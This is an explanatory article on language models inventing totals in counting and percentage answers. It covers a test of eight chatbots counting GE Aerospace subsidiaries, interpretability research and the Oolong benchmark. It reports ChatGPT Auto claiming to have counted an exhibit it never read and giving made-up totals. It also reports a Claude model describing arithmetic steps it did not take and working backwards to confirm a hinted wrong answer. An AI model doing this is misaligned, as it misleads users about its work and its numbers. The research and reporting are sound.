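# Invented totals in language models' counting and percentage answers: sound-looking calculations on made-up inputs

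## What an invented total is, and how it differs from an arithmetic slip

People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how many items in a collection have some property, or what share of them do. A proper answer needs the size of the collection and the number of items with the property. Sometimes a model has neither number but writes out the calculation anyway, using a made-up collection size as the denominator. The answer can then be worthless even though the division is correct. Researchers call unsupported model output hallucination, and this kind is easy to mistake for bad arithmetic.

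Suppose an archive holds 268 letters, and 51 of them mention illness, so the true share is 51/268, or 19.0%. A historian asks a chatbot for the share. The chatbot has no access to the archive or its catalogue, but it answers that 63 of the 412 letters mention illness, or 15.3%. The division is correct, but the chatbot made up both counts.

A model could make other mistakes on the same question. With the right numbers, it could divide badly and give 51/268 as 19.3%. With access to all 268 letters, it could overlook two of the 51 and report 49, or 18.3%. With no access to the letters, it could write 57 of 300, which is 19.0%, the right percentage but calculated from two invented numbers.

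### Inputs, totals and grounding

An *input* is a number or fact that a calculation starts from, and the *derivation* is the written steps from the inputs to the answer. The *total* is the number of items in the collection asked about, which is the denominator in a percentage. An input is *grounded* if someone can trace it to the question, a supplied document, a checkable fact or the output of a tool (external software the model can use, such as a database). An *invented total* is one the model states without having counted it, read it or been given it. The 412 is an invented total. The 63 is also invented, and the whole line is a *structural hallucination*, which here means a well-formed calculation with at least one made-up input. Giving 51/268 as 19.3% is an *arithmetic slip*, a wrong operation on correct inputs. Finding 49 letters instead of 51 is a *miscount*, a wrong tally of items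 the model had access to.

Whether a total is grounded is a separate question from whether it is true. If the archive's catalogue misprints the number of letters as 286, a model that copies the figure gives a grounded but false total. A model that guesses 268 and happens to be right has still invented its total. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports. They separate factuality (whether the claim is correct) from source faithfulness (whether the supplied evidence supports it), and note that a true statement from outside a designated document can still count as unsupported.

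They also keep a third label, "unknown", which matters for archives. If the historian had supplied the catalogue and asked for an answer from it, a total that isn't in the catalogue is unsupported. But if the chatbot was allowed to use anything it had learned, failing to find a source for 412 does not prove the figure false, and it stays "unknown" until someone finds out how many letters there are.

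### Valid and sound

Logicians distinguish valid arguments from sound ones. A deductive argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: if every toaster is golden and anything golden can travel through time, then every toaster can travel through time. The chatbot's answer is also valid, since if the archive held 412 letters and 63 of them mentioned illness, the share would be 15.3%.

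Crossing the truth of the inputs with the correctness of the arithmetic gives four cells:

| | Right arithmetic | Wrong arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| **True inputs** | 51/268 = 19.0% | 51/268 = 19.3% (arithmetic slip) |
| **False inputs** | 63/412 = 15.3% (invented inputs); 49/268 = 18.3% (miscount); 57/300 = 19.0% (invented inputs, right by luck) | 63/412 = 16.3% (invented inputs and a slip) |

A result is only worth believing if its inputs are true and its arithmetic is right. But other cases in the table can also produce a correct percentage, as 57/300 does. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* makes the general point that a valid argument can have false premises and a true conclusion. A grader who looks only at the final percentage would give 57/300 full marks, so catching the error requires scoring inputs and arithmetic separately.

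The logician's grid puts the miscount and the invented total in the same cell, because both are false inputs followed by correct division. But a model can fix a miscount by recounting letters it already has, while it needs the catalogue to replace an invented total. The grid also misplaces lucky guesses. If a model made up both 268 and 51, they would be classed as true inputs because they happen to be correct. Sorting these cases requires checking where a number came from as well as whether it is right.

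Yu and colleagues organize their scheme around repair for this reason. The repair starts with the value's source when a calculation uses an unsupported value, and with the faulty step when the value is correct but the arithmetic is wrong. If later calculations reuse the bad number, correcting it where it first appears doesn't correct them. For example, if the chatbot compares its 15.3% with the figure for another archive and then draws a conclusion about public health in two towns, correcting only the 412 fixes neither the comparison nor the conclusion.

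An older paper, *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024), already separated the two faults. It sorted the errors in models' mathematical reasoning into six types, including "calculation error", which a tool can check, and "fabrication", meaning facts that nobody can verify against the world or the problem. But an invented total can fall under different types depending on whether a catalogue exists, even though the model did the same thing in both cases. If there is no catalogue, 412 is a fabrication. If there is one and it gives 268, 412 contradicts a known fact, which the paper classes as "factual inconsistency".

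Applying such labels to real output takes some judgment. Two members of Yu's laboratory independently marked 48 written chains of reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for invalid steps and 0.65 for unsupported premises. With only 48 cases, the gap is too small to be strong evidence, but it suggests that unsupported premises are no easier to spot than invalid steps.

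Models also invent inputs in problems that don't involve percentages. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave six reasoning models (models trained to write out long chains of steps before answering) puzzles about coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. The models sometimes invented links, and this accounted for a significant fraction of their wrong answers. Each puzzle listed every link, so a model can get its inputs wrong even when they are in the prompt.

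### How far off the answer will be

Write N for the true total and k for the true count, so that the true share is p = k/N. Write N′, k′ and p′ for the model's versions. Dividing one share by the other gives

p′/p = (k′/k) / (N′/N)

The factor by which the percentage is off equals the count's error factor, k′/k, divided by the total's, N′/N. For the chatbot's answer, k′/k is 63/51, or 1.24, and N′/N is 412/268, or 1.54. Their quotient is 0.80, so the percentage is a fifth too low, even though the chatbot overstated both the count and the total.

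Errors in the same direction therefore cancel, either partly or almost completely. With 57 of 300, the count is 11.8% too high and the total 11.9% too high, so the percentage is still about right. Errors in opposite directions compound, so 40 of 412 gives 9.7%, about half the true share. Correcting only one of the numbers can also make the percentage worse. If the model had the correct count of 51 and invented only the total, it would answer 51/412, or 12.4%, which is further from the true share than the 15.3% it got by inventing both numbers.

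Errors in an invented count and an invented total may well cancel more often than they would by chance. A model that makes up both will tend to choose a count that gives a believable share, and believable shares are often close to the true ones. This doesn't protect answers to "how many" questions. If the model applies a correct share of 19% to an invented total of 412 letters, it reports 78 letters about illness when there are 51, so the answer is too high by the same proportion as the total.

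A bare percentage also gives almost no clue to its denominator. The figure 19.0% fits 4 of 21, 11 of 58, 19 of 100, 51 of 268 and 57 of 300, and for any total of 1,000 or more, some whole number of items will round to it. Knowing the true total helps a little. No whole number of letters out of 268 gives 19.3% (51 gives 19.0% and 52 gives 19.4%), so a reader who knows the size of the archive can catch the arithmetic slip without opening the letters. The same check would catch roughly three in four random percentages given to one decimal place. It would not catch the chatbot's 15.3%, because 41 of 268 also rounds to that. If the chatbot rounds to whole percentages, the check is useless for any collection of a hundred items or more.

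### Why a number fills the gap

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a piece of a number. Models split numbers differently. The Llama 3 models treat 412 as one token, while the Qwen models write it digit by digit. At each step, the model computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the question was about letters in an archive and the answer so far reads "63 of the", the likely continuation is a number followed by "letters", because in the text that models learn from, people who begin a fraction nearly always finish it.

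OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes what a model can learn from patterns, such as spelling and matching parentheses, from arbitrary facts, such as a pet's birthday. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent rules, but a model can't infer a birthday from patterns if it didn't appear often enough in the training data. Division also follows consistent rules, while the size of a particular archive is an arbitrary fact. A model trained this way is therefore likely to get the form of the calculation right but the total wrong.

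A model may, however, settle on a percentage before it writes the fraction. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that followed some of the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model settled on the rhyme word before it began the second line. Given a hard problem and a hint at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. Asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. Anthropic did not test totals, but a model that had already settled on "about 19%" could work backwards to 57 of 300, in which case the count and the total would have played no part in producing the percentage. This is only a possibility, because the method captures just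 a fraction of what happens inside the model, even on short prompts.

The same experiments bear on why the model answers at all. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default, because a circuit that is normally on leads it to reply that it lacks the information. Signs of a familiar name turn that circuit off, which can happen by mistake when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about it. A question about the obscure letter count of a well-known archive seems likely to cause this mistake. The model is also under pressure to finish what it has begun. In one case, researchers tricked it into starting to give dangerous instructions, and it managed to refuse only after completing a grammatical sentence.

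*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that models fill an open slot in an answer. Usman gave thirteen models inputs that could not answer the question, such as a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but no reply text, and asked what people were saying, varying only the answer format. In free prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made up a reaction 2% of the time. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood of the replies, it made one up in all 40 trials. When every field also allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, it never made one up.

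In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It chose a customer mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, because the quotation field took free text and the model could write that no quote was available. Usman's fields held moods, themes and quotations, never numbers, so applying this result to totals is an inference. It is a fairly small one, because the denominator of a fraction leaves about as little room for a disclaimer as a fixed list does.

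But a model can refuse to fill the slot. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form about the post in all 40 trials, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made things up in 90% of its trials. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training and not from size, which fits his numbers, though outsiders cannot see how the three models' training differed. Adding a way out to the form helped much less with smaller models. Usman forced five of them to produce valid forms that always allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and in 203 trials they never used either option on the fields that mattered.

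Grading that counts only right answers adds to the pressure to guess. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher under such grading. *Abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying which information is missing, scores nothing, while a guessed total is occasionally correct.

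### Arithmetic slips have become rarer

When a leading model gives a wrong percentage, there is now much less reason to suspect the division first than there was a few years ago. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, asks models for seven products, five times each, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the original run in May 2025, no model got the nine-digit product right. In the update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored only 10. The test's author points out a flaw in the comparison. The 2025 run used a rounded reference answer for the hardest product, so it could have marked a correct answer wrong, and nobody reran the older models.

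Single rows from *llm calculations v02*, a public log dated 3 July 2026, show the same change on a smaller multiplication. Asked for 347 × 147, GPT-3.5 answered 50,909 and GPT-4o-mini answered 51,129, while GPT-5.5 gave the correct 51,009. The two older models also got it right when they had a calculator.

Language models still make arithmetic slips. The newest study, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026), covers 16,991 multiplications by five small models that had no tools and could not write out their working. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Larger models also slip when the calculations are long enough and they have to answer at once. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written steps, most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but five-digit ones are beyond even frontier models. *AI-rithmetic*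 (2026) tested 2025 models on additions of up to 100 digits and found that most made errors by the time the numbers reached 20 digits. These findings have little bearing on an archive of 268 letters.

When Qwen3.5-2B, one of the small models, got a product wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average, because it had the rough size right and some digits wrong. The hypothetical slip of 19.3% for 19.0% is about that large. An invented total can be off by half or by a factor of ten, because it isn't based on the true one. A calculator, the usual fix for slips, doesn't help with invented totals, since it returns 15.3% for 63 out of 412 whether or not those counts are real.

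### A failure without an agreed name

The phrase "structural hallucination" already has other uses. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) uses it for a mismatch between the relations in a model's output and those in a documented source, such as which concepts are linked, who influenced whom, and which papers cite which. In one test, he asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to reconstruct entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. The book's entry on greatness has cross-references to infinity, importance, superiority, multitude, completeness and wonder. The model returned power, influence, eminence and excellence, none of which match. Each is a sensible neighbor for greatness, and his point is that checking single statements would miss the fault, which lies in the pattern of links. This kind of error involves no calculation. *How Large Language Models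 are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses "structural" in another sense, claiming that hallucination follows from the architecture of these models and is not a temporary defect.

Several rival names come closer. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "ungrounded reasoning" to mean carrying on with an inference when necessary information is missing, and stresses that this is not a failure of logical ability. An invented total is a clear instance, though the term also covers reasoning without numbers. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) calls the same behavior a "silent hallucination" when the model fills the gap without comment, and an "explicit assumption" when it writes something like "assuming the archive holds 400 letters". The distinction is worth keeping because a reader can correct an assumption that is stated.

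*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) uses "numerical hallucination" for any value in the output that nobody can trace to the input, whether or not the model then uses it in a calculation. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses "mirage" only for answers that describe an image the user never supplied, and contrasts this with making up details about an input that exists. If we extended that term to text, it would cover the historian's chatbot but not a model that had read half the letters and guessed at the rest.

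Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use "procedural hallucination" for cases where the correct value is in the text, sometimes because the model has just worked it out, but the model reports a different one. An invented total is nearly the opposite, because the text contains no correct value to report.

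## Eight chatbots count the subsidiaries in a company filing

In March 2026 Kelvin Law, who writes about AI in accounting and finance, asked eight AI products how many subsidiaries the American jet-engine maker GE Aerospace lists in its annual report for 2024. *Your AI Can't Count* (2026) describes the test. American public companies file this report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it online. The subsidiaries are named in an attachment, Exhibit 21. The essay is attributed to Law because his personal site carries another essay from the same blog, *Here is what that U-shape means for enterprises*.

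The correct answer is 80, because Law asked only about the subsidiaries listed in Exhibit 21 of GE Aerospace's filing. The exhibit has one company per row, in a table of 44 rows followed by a table of 36, and a recount of the rows matches Law's. The company has more subsidiaries than these, and the next exhibit in the filing lists three that Exhibit 21 leaves out, including GE Capital Funding, LLC.

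He made ten attempts, three of them with ChatGPT's Auto setting. Eight attempts produced a number, and one of the numbers was right.

| Product | Answer | What it did, by Law's account | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 228 | Searched at least seven sources, including SEC filings | Probably a mixture of filing years |
| ChatGPT Auto, run 2 | 154 | Searched the web, never read the exhibit | Invented total |
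| ChatGPT Auto, run 1 | 149 | The same | Invented total |
| ChatGPT Auto, run 3 | 127 | The same | Invented total |
| DeepSeek | 84 | Read the exhibit and listed real companies | Miscount |
| Kimi | 82 | Copied the figure from another website | Borrowed figure |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 80 | Fetched the exhibit and counted rows with code | Correct |
| Google AI Mode | 14 | Found part of the list | Partial reading |
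| Gemini | None | Replied that it did not know | Abstention |
| Claude | None | Could not fetch the 2024 exhibit | Abstention |

### Where the wrong numbers came from

The three ChatGPT Auto answers are the clearest invented totals. Law reports that the product found fragments on secondary websites and never read the filing. It still described its number as "based on direct counting of entities listed in Exhibit 21" and attached a confidence rating. His text gives that rating as high in all three runs, but his table lists it as "fair" for the run that produced 127. The list did not change between runs, so three different answers cannot all be counts of it. Asking again is therefore a useful check.

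Law also suggests that 149 or 154 is roughly what you would get by removing some companies, but not the right ones, from the previous year's list. He has no direct evidence for this, and even if the numbers did partly come from that list, the product would still have reported a count it never made.

The previous year's list was much longer because General Electric was splitting up. The company separated its healthcare business on 3 January 2023 and its energy business, GE Vernova, on 2 April 2024, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2024. The list for 2023 still included the Vernova companies, and Law puts it at about 200 entries.

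He thinks Perplexity reached 228 by combining the two lists without removing duplicates, but 200 and 80 make 280. Removing duplicates would give 228 if 52 of the 80 companies were also on the older list and the other 28 were new or renamed. That is possible, but Perplexity's log shows which documents it searched, not how it arrived at its number. It may have had the right documents and still made up the total.

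DeepSeek's total of 84 is an ordinary miscount. The model named real subsidiaries in the right order but ended up with four too many. Law suspects the error came from the break between the two tables, where the column headings repeat, but he did not find the four extras. Kimi took its total of 82 from Billiver, a site that tracks SEC filings. That total is grounded, since anyone can trace it to Billiver, but it is false. Kimi had also found the exhibit and could have counted the rows.

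Google AI Mode's answer of 14 is harder to classify. The companies it listed were real, and it may have counted them correctly. But it had only part of the exhibit, as often happens when search software gives a model a few passages from a long document, and it reported the number of companies in that part as the total.

The products that worked from the whole exhibit, or from another site's count of it, were off by 5% at most. All the other numbers were off by more than half. Averaging doesn't correct the errors, since the mean of the eight numbers is 115 and the median is 105.5. If ChatGPT Auto is included only once, the median drops to 83, but a user who saw only the six numbers couldn't tell that the middle ones were accurate.

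### The correct count and the two abstentions

ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, told Law that it would check the filing itself rather than rely on secondary summaries. It went to EDGAR, the SEC's public database, found the exhibit and detected that the list was in two tables. Its displayed reasoning then mentions counting lines and verifying the count with Python. A short program can count 80 rows without skipping or repeating any, and its total comes from the filing, not from the model's guess at a likely one.

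The model needed the right document as well as the code. It also found Billiver's figure of 82 and a page on Fintel, another financial-data site, with the list for 2023. If it had run the same program on that older list, it would have got an accurate count of about 200, but that would have been the wrong answer to Law's question.

Claude faced a similar choice with less data. It tried EDGAR but hit the SEC's request limit and could get only the 2023 list. It pointed out that the 2024 list would be shorter because of the Vernova separation, named some companies that had gone, and declined to give a total. The 200 or so entries it had would have been a believable answer, but two and a half times the correct number. Gemini also gave no total, but it listed seven steps for finding the answer on EDGAR.

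These results aren't enough to rank the products, because Law asked one question about one filing and asked most of the products only once. On a second attempt, DeepSeek might have reached 80 or Gemini might have guessed. Each product also combines a model with search tools and settings, and ChatGPT gave both the correct answer and three of the worst ones, depending on the setting. Law had no full log of what most of the products read, so he partly inferred how they went wrong from their answers and citations. The test is good evidence that widely used products made such errors in early 2026, but weak evidence of how often, and the companies have released newer models since.

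### What a wrong total does to later calculations

An analyst might want to know what share of the subsidiaries on GE Aerospace's list are Irish. The exhibit lists 80 subsidiaries, seven of them Irish, so the share is 8.75%. If the analyst counted the seven correctly but used the total of 154 from ChatGPT Auto's second run, the share would come out as 4.5%. GE Aerospace would then appear less reliant on Irish subsidiaries than a competitor with a 6% share, when it is actually more reliant. DeepSeek's incorrect total of 84 would make little difference here, since it gives a share of 8.3%.

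A comparison over time goes wrong in the same way. Law's figure of about 200 subsidiaries for 2023 means the list shrank by 60% in a year. Using 154 as the new total gives a drop of only 23%, so the analyst would miss most of the effect of the breakup. Law remarks that an auditor would find 154 reasonable for a large multinational.

A chatbot that reads only part of the list gets both the count and the total wrong, for the same reason. The list is alphabetical, and the first Irish company is in row 30. Law's description suggests but does not establish that Google AI Mode's 14 companies were the first 14 rows. If they were, an analyst working from them would conclude that GE Aerospace lists no Irish subsidiaries.

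A share can be wrong even when the total is correct, if the count divided by that total is wrong. The exhibit lists the location of the 14 British companies as "United Kingdom & Northern Ireland". A program that searched the rows for "Ireland" would therefore count 21 of the 80 companies as Irish and report 26%, three times the true figure.

### How a model can describe a count it never made

ChatGPT Auto's remark about direct counting probably did more to make its answers convincing than the numbers did. A model can describe its method without consulting any record of it, as researchers at Anthropic have observed with a simple addition problem, so the remark may not be a report, even a dishonest one, of what the model did.

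Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model, followed which of its internal features influenced the answer, and checked their findings by changing features in the real model. Two calculations ran in parallel. One approximated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gave 95.

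The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had traced a different one. They also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features active, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

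Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do them through a separate process that adjusted its internal workings until the answers came out right. People who explain an addition usually mention carrying, so the model does too. The same reasoning would apply to a filing. People who state how many companies are on a list have usually counted them, so a sentence about counting is likely to come next. Law gives a similar explanation for ChatGPT Auto's remark.

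In the addition example, the answer was right, so the false explanation did no harm. The cosine problem from the same research is closer to an invented total. In that problem, the model worked backwards from a hinted answer. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the researchers had asked the model to double-check the hinted answer, which was wrong, and the model wrote steps that supported it.

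Suppose the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user says the result should be 4. A model working backwards from that answer writes 0.8 for the cosine, multiplies it by 5 and confirms the user's answer. The multiplication is correct, but the model invented the 0.8 to get the expected result.

The model had no suggested answer to work from and apparently guessed, but it wrote that it had used a calculator. This is the closest match to ChatGPT Auto's answers, which also named a reliable method alongside a made-up number.

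This is only an analogy, because nobody has traced what happened inside ChatGPT Auto. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024. The tracing method gave its developers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes as proof that these mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

Other researchers have studied chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before an answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that these chains often differ from the computation that produces the answer. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares them to what a tutor might say when helping a student. The comparison fits the addition example well, since carrying the 1 is a correct way to add 36 and 59 and would make a good lesson.

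Writing out steps can change how a model reaches an answer, at least in some models, even if the steps describe the process poorly. Chen, Plaat and van Stein regard it as unresolved whether written steps reflect a model's internal reasoning, and tested two small models on school mathematics problems. They took some of the internal features that were active when a model wrote out its steps and inserted them into a run where it answered directly. This made the answer significantly more probable in the larger model, which has 2.8 billion adjustable values, but had no reliable effect in the smaller one, which has 70 million.

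Claims about tools are much easier to check than claims about internal reasoning, because fetching a page and running a program both happen outside the model, where software can record them. A log with no request for Exhibit 21 would have refuted the claim of direct counting. The same standard applies to ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking's correct answer, since its mention of a Python check was also the model's own description. That description is more believable than ChatGPT Auto's because the total was right and the model had identified the split between the two tables, but the best evidence would be the program and its output.

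## Counting and proportions over long texts: the Oolong benchmark

DeepSeek had all 80 rows of GE Aerospace's exhibit and still reported 84. Longer collections give a model more chances to miscount, and the Oolong benchmark (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, *OOLONG*, 2025), a standard set of test questions, measures how well models count and compare across them. The prompt contains hundreds of short texts, or whole transcripts of a spoken game, and the model has to count or compare categories. Everything the answer depends on is in the prompt, so the model has no need to make up a number.

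The researchers name a task in ZeroSCROLLS, a 2023 benchmark, as Oolong's closest ancestor. The task gives a model a set of customer reviews and asks what percentage are positive, so the model has to count both the positive reviews and the whole set. Most tests of long prompts instead check whether a model can find a few relevant facts in mostly irrelevant text.

### Short texts with a stated total

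The synthetic half of Oolong uses ten public collections of short texts, each already sorted into two to ten categories. The collections include text messages (spam or not), film reviews (positive or negative) and news stories by topic. The prompt gives each text with a date and a user number but not its category, which the model has to work out.

Classifying any single text is easy. The researchers removed texts that two weaker models both misclassified, at most 0.635% of any collection, because many of them had wrong labels. They also drew a new random mix of categories for each prompt, so knowing that most text messages aren't spam doesn't help a model.

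The prompts range from about 1,000 tokens to 4 million, doubling at each step. Most published comparisons use 128,000 tokens. For comparison, the first Harry Potter book is about 100,000 tokens long, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026). Based on the average length of the texts, a prompt of 128,000 tokens holds over 300 film reviews, or about 2,700 short statements about what words mean.

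The simplest questions are about the whole list: which category is most or least common, whether one category is more common than another, and how many texts are in a given category. Others cover only the texts from certain users, or involve dates, such as how many months had more texts in one category than in another.

Each prompt also states how many texts it contains. Suppose there are 2,700 texts, 702 of them in the category asked about, and the model answers 640. Dividing that answer by 2,700 would give 23.7% instead of the correct 26.0%. The whole error would come from the numerator, since the prompt gives the correct denominator. For questions about certain users, however, the model also has to count the denominator, because the prompt doesn't say how many texts those users wrote.

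### Dice rolls without a stated total

The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays Dungeons & Dragons, a storytelling game in which dice decide whether a character's actions succeed. Each prompt contains one to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. Fans recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and the researchers use these statistics as the answer key.

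The questions include how many rolls there were, how many a particular character made, and which spell came first. Another is what percentage of the rolls had a given value, to the nearest whole number. The prompt does not give the total number of rolls, so a model could invent both the numerator and the denominator.

Counting rolls takes some understanding of the game. In one passage the players and the game's narrator call out more than a dozen numbers, but there are only seven rolls. In another, a player takes back a roll and makes it again, and the two should count as one. A program that searched the transcript for numbers would get both passages wrong.

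Because the fans' statistics are public, Bertsch and colleagues checked whether models had memorized them. They gave three models 100 questions with the episode numbers but no transcripts, and told them to answer even if unsure. The best single run got six right. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.3 correct answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.7 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.3. The researchers attributed the correct numbers to luck, since no model gave consistent numbers when asked again. ChatGPT Auto's three answers about GE Aerospace varied in the same way, although, unlike these models, it had not been told to guess.

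### Scores fall as the prompts grow

The revised version of the paper includes models released since the first one. These are some of its scores, out of 100:

| Model | Short texts, 8K tokens | Short texts, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
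| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on the short texts at 128,000 tokens. A nearly correct count earns partial credit, so the scores are not exactly percentages of correct answers.

Models from later in 2026 still make errors on the short texts when they answer by reading alone. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol 50 of the questions at 128,000 tokens, and it scored 64%. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so this score is no evidence that it beats Gemini 3 Pro. Sandlund generated his own questions in the same style, 30 at each length, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 72% at 10,000 tokens to 48% at 320,000.

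Letting the model work on the text with software makes a larger difference. GPT-5.6-sol scored 86% on the same 50 questions when it ran inside mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model open files and run commands. Each question also cost $0.22 instead of $0.69. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on 199 questions of all lengths. The model scored 59% when it read the full text, 64% when it could call further copies of a model on parts of the text, and 72% as a coding agent.

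Pham and colleagues explain that the short texts suit this approach because a system can classify each text separately and then add up the results. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the test by arguing that people often paste in a long document and simply ask their question.

Splitting up the text can introduce new counting errors. If a cut falls inside an item, two copies of the model might both count it, or neither might. Sandlund trained a small model to avoid this by assigning each item to the part where it begins. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the same tools but no such training, cost more than $300 to run on a test of 100 questions and still overcounted. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) also found that when one model handed large counting jobs to another, the second counted unreliably.

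Software helps less with the transcripts, where the meaning of a line can depend on what the players said much earlier. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and a code interpreter instead of the full transcript, it scored 16 points lower on one episode and 18 points lower on two than when it read everything. But a model can't read everything when a collection is too large for its prompt.

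### Where the points go

A model can get a count wrong by misclassifying the texts or by adding them up incorrectly. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote the correct category next to every text and asked the questions again. The scores of the four models they tested rose by between 0.79 and 10.9 points. The gain was not consistently larger for longer prompts, as it should have been if small classification errors were accumulating. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, gained no more than GPT-5. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is aggregation, which involves finding the relevant items and combining them.

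A test on the transcripts gave a similar result. Adding a list of spell levels or roll types for the questions that depend on them raised GPT-5's score on single episodes by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6.

But "aggregation" here also includes failures to answer, which get no points with or without the categories. DeepSeek-R1 tried to classify every text in writing before answering, and it gave no answer in 56% of the 2,400 outputs that the researchers sampled. In one case it ran out of tokens on the twentieth of only 21 sentence pairs. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out on 64% of the questions about short texts and Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. A missing answer lowers the score as much as a badly wrong number would, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

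When a model gives a wrong number, the score can't show whether it miscounted or guessed. GPT-5-nano, which OpenAI lets users run at different levels of reasoning effort, provides some indirect evidence. Higher effort helped only on prompts of up to about 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that up to this length the model has enough room to write down a category for every text. If they are right, an exact figure for a longer prompt probably doesn't come from a full count. It may be estimated from part of the list or invented, even though the whole collection was in the prompt. Telling these apart would require reading the model's written working, and even that can describe a count the model never did.

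### How Oolong scores a wrong number

When the answer is a category, a date or a user, only an exact match counts. When it is a number, the score is

0.75^|y − ŷ|

where y is the true count and ŷ is the model's. An exact answer earns 1 point. Being off by one earns 0.75, by two 0.56, by five 0.24 and by ten 0.06.

This scoring gives a fair amount of credit for blind guesses on short lists. The researchers' guessing baseline divides the stated number of texts by the number of categories, so with 100 texts and four categories it answers 25. If the true count is 27, the answer is off by two and scores 0.75², or 0.56, without any counting. A model that said it couldn't count the texts reliably would get 0.

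The rule is very strict on long lists because it depends on the absolute error, not the error relative to the count. Suppose a model's counts are always 2% too low. If the true count is 50, it answers 49 and scores 0.75. If the true count is 1,000, it answers 980 and scores 0.003. Some of the fall in scores on longer prompts must therefore come from the scoring rule, at least for questions with numerical answers. The score for random guessing also falls, from 23% at 10,000 tokens to 16% at 320,000 in Sandlund's version, probably in part for this reason.

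The percentage questions about dice have a different weakness, which is that a model can answer "5%" without reading the transcript, because a fair twenty-sided die shows each number 5% of the time. If an episode had 80 rolls of such a die, answering "5%" would score a little over 0.6 on average. As with the 57 of 300 letters, a believable share can be close to the true one even if the model never counted.

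### Why such grading rewards guessing

OpenAI's point that models gain by guessing when only right answers count also applies to Oolong. If a right answer earns 1 point, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score however small p is. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring those that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks OpenAI examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong. The tenth used a more flexible scale but could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up facts. Oolong's partial credit strengthens the incentive, because a guessed count can earn points without being exactly right.

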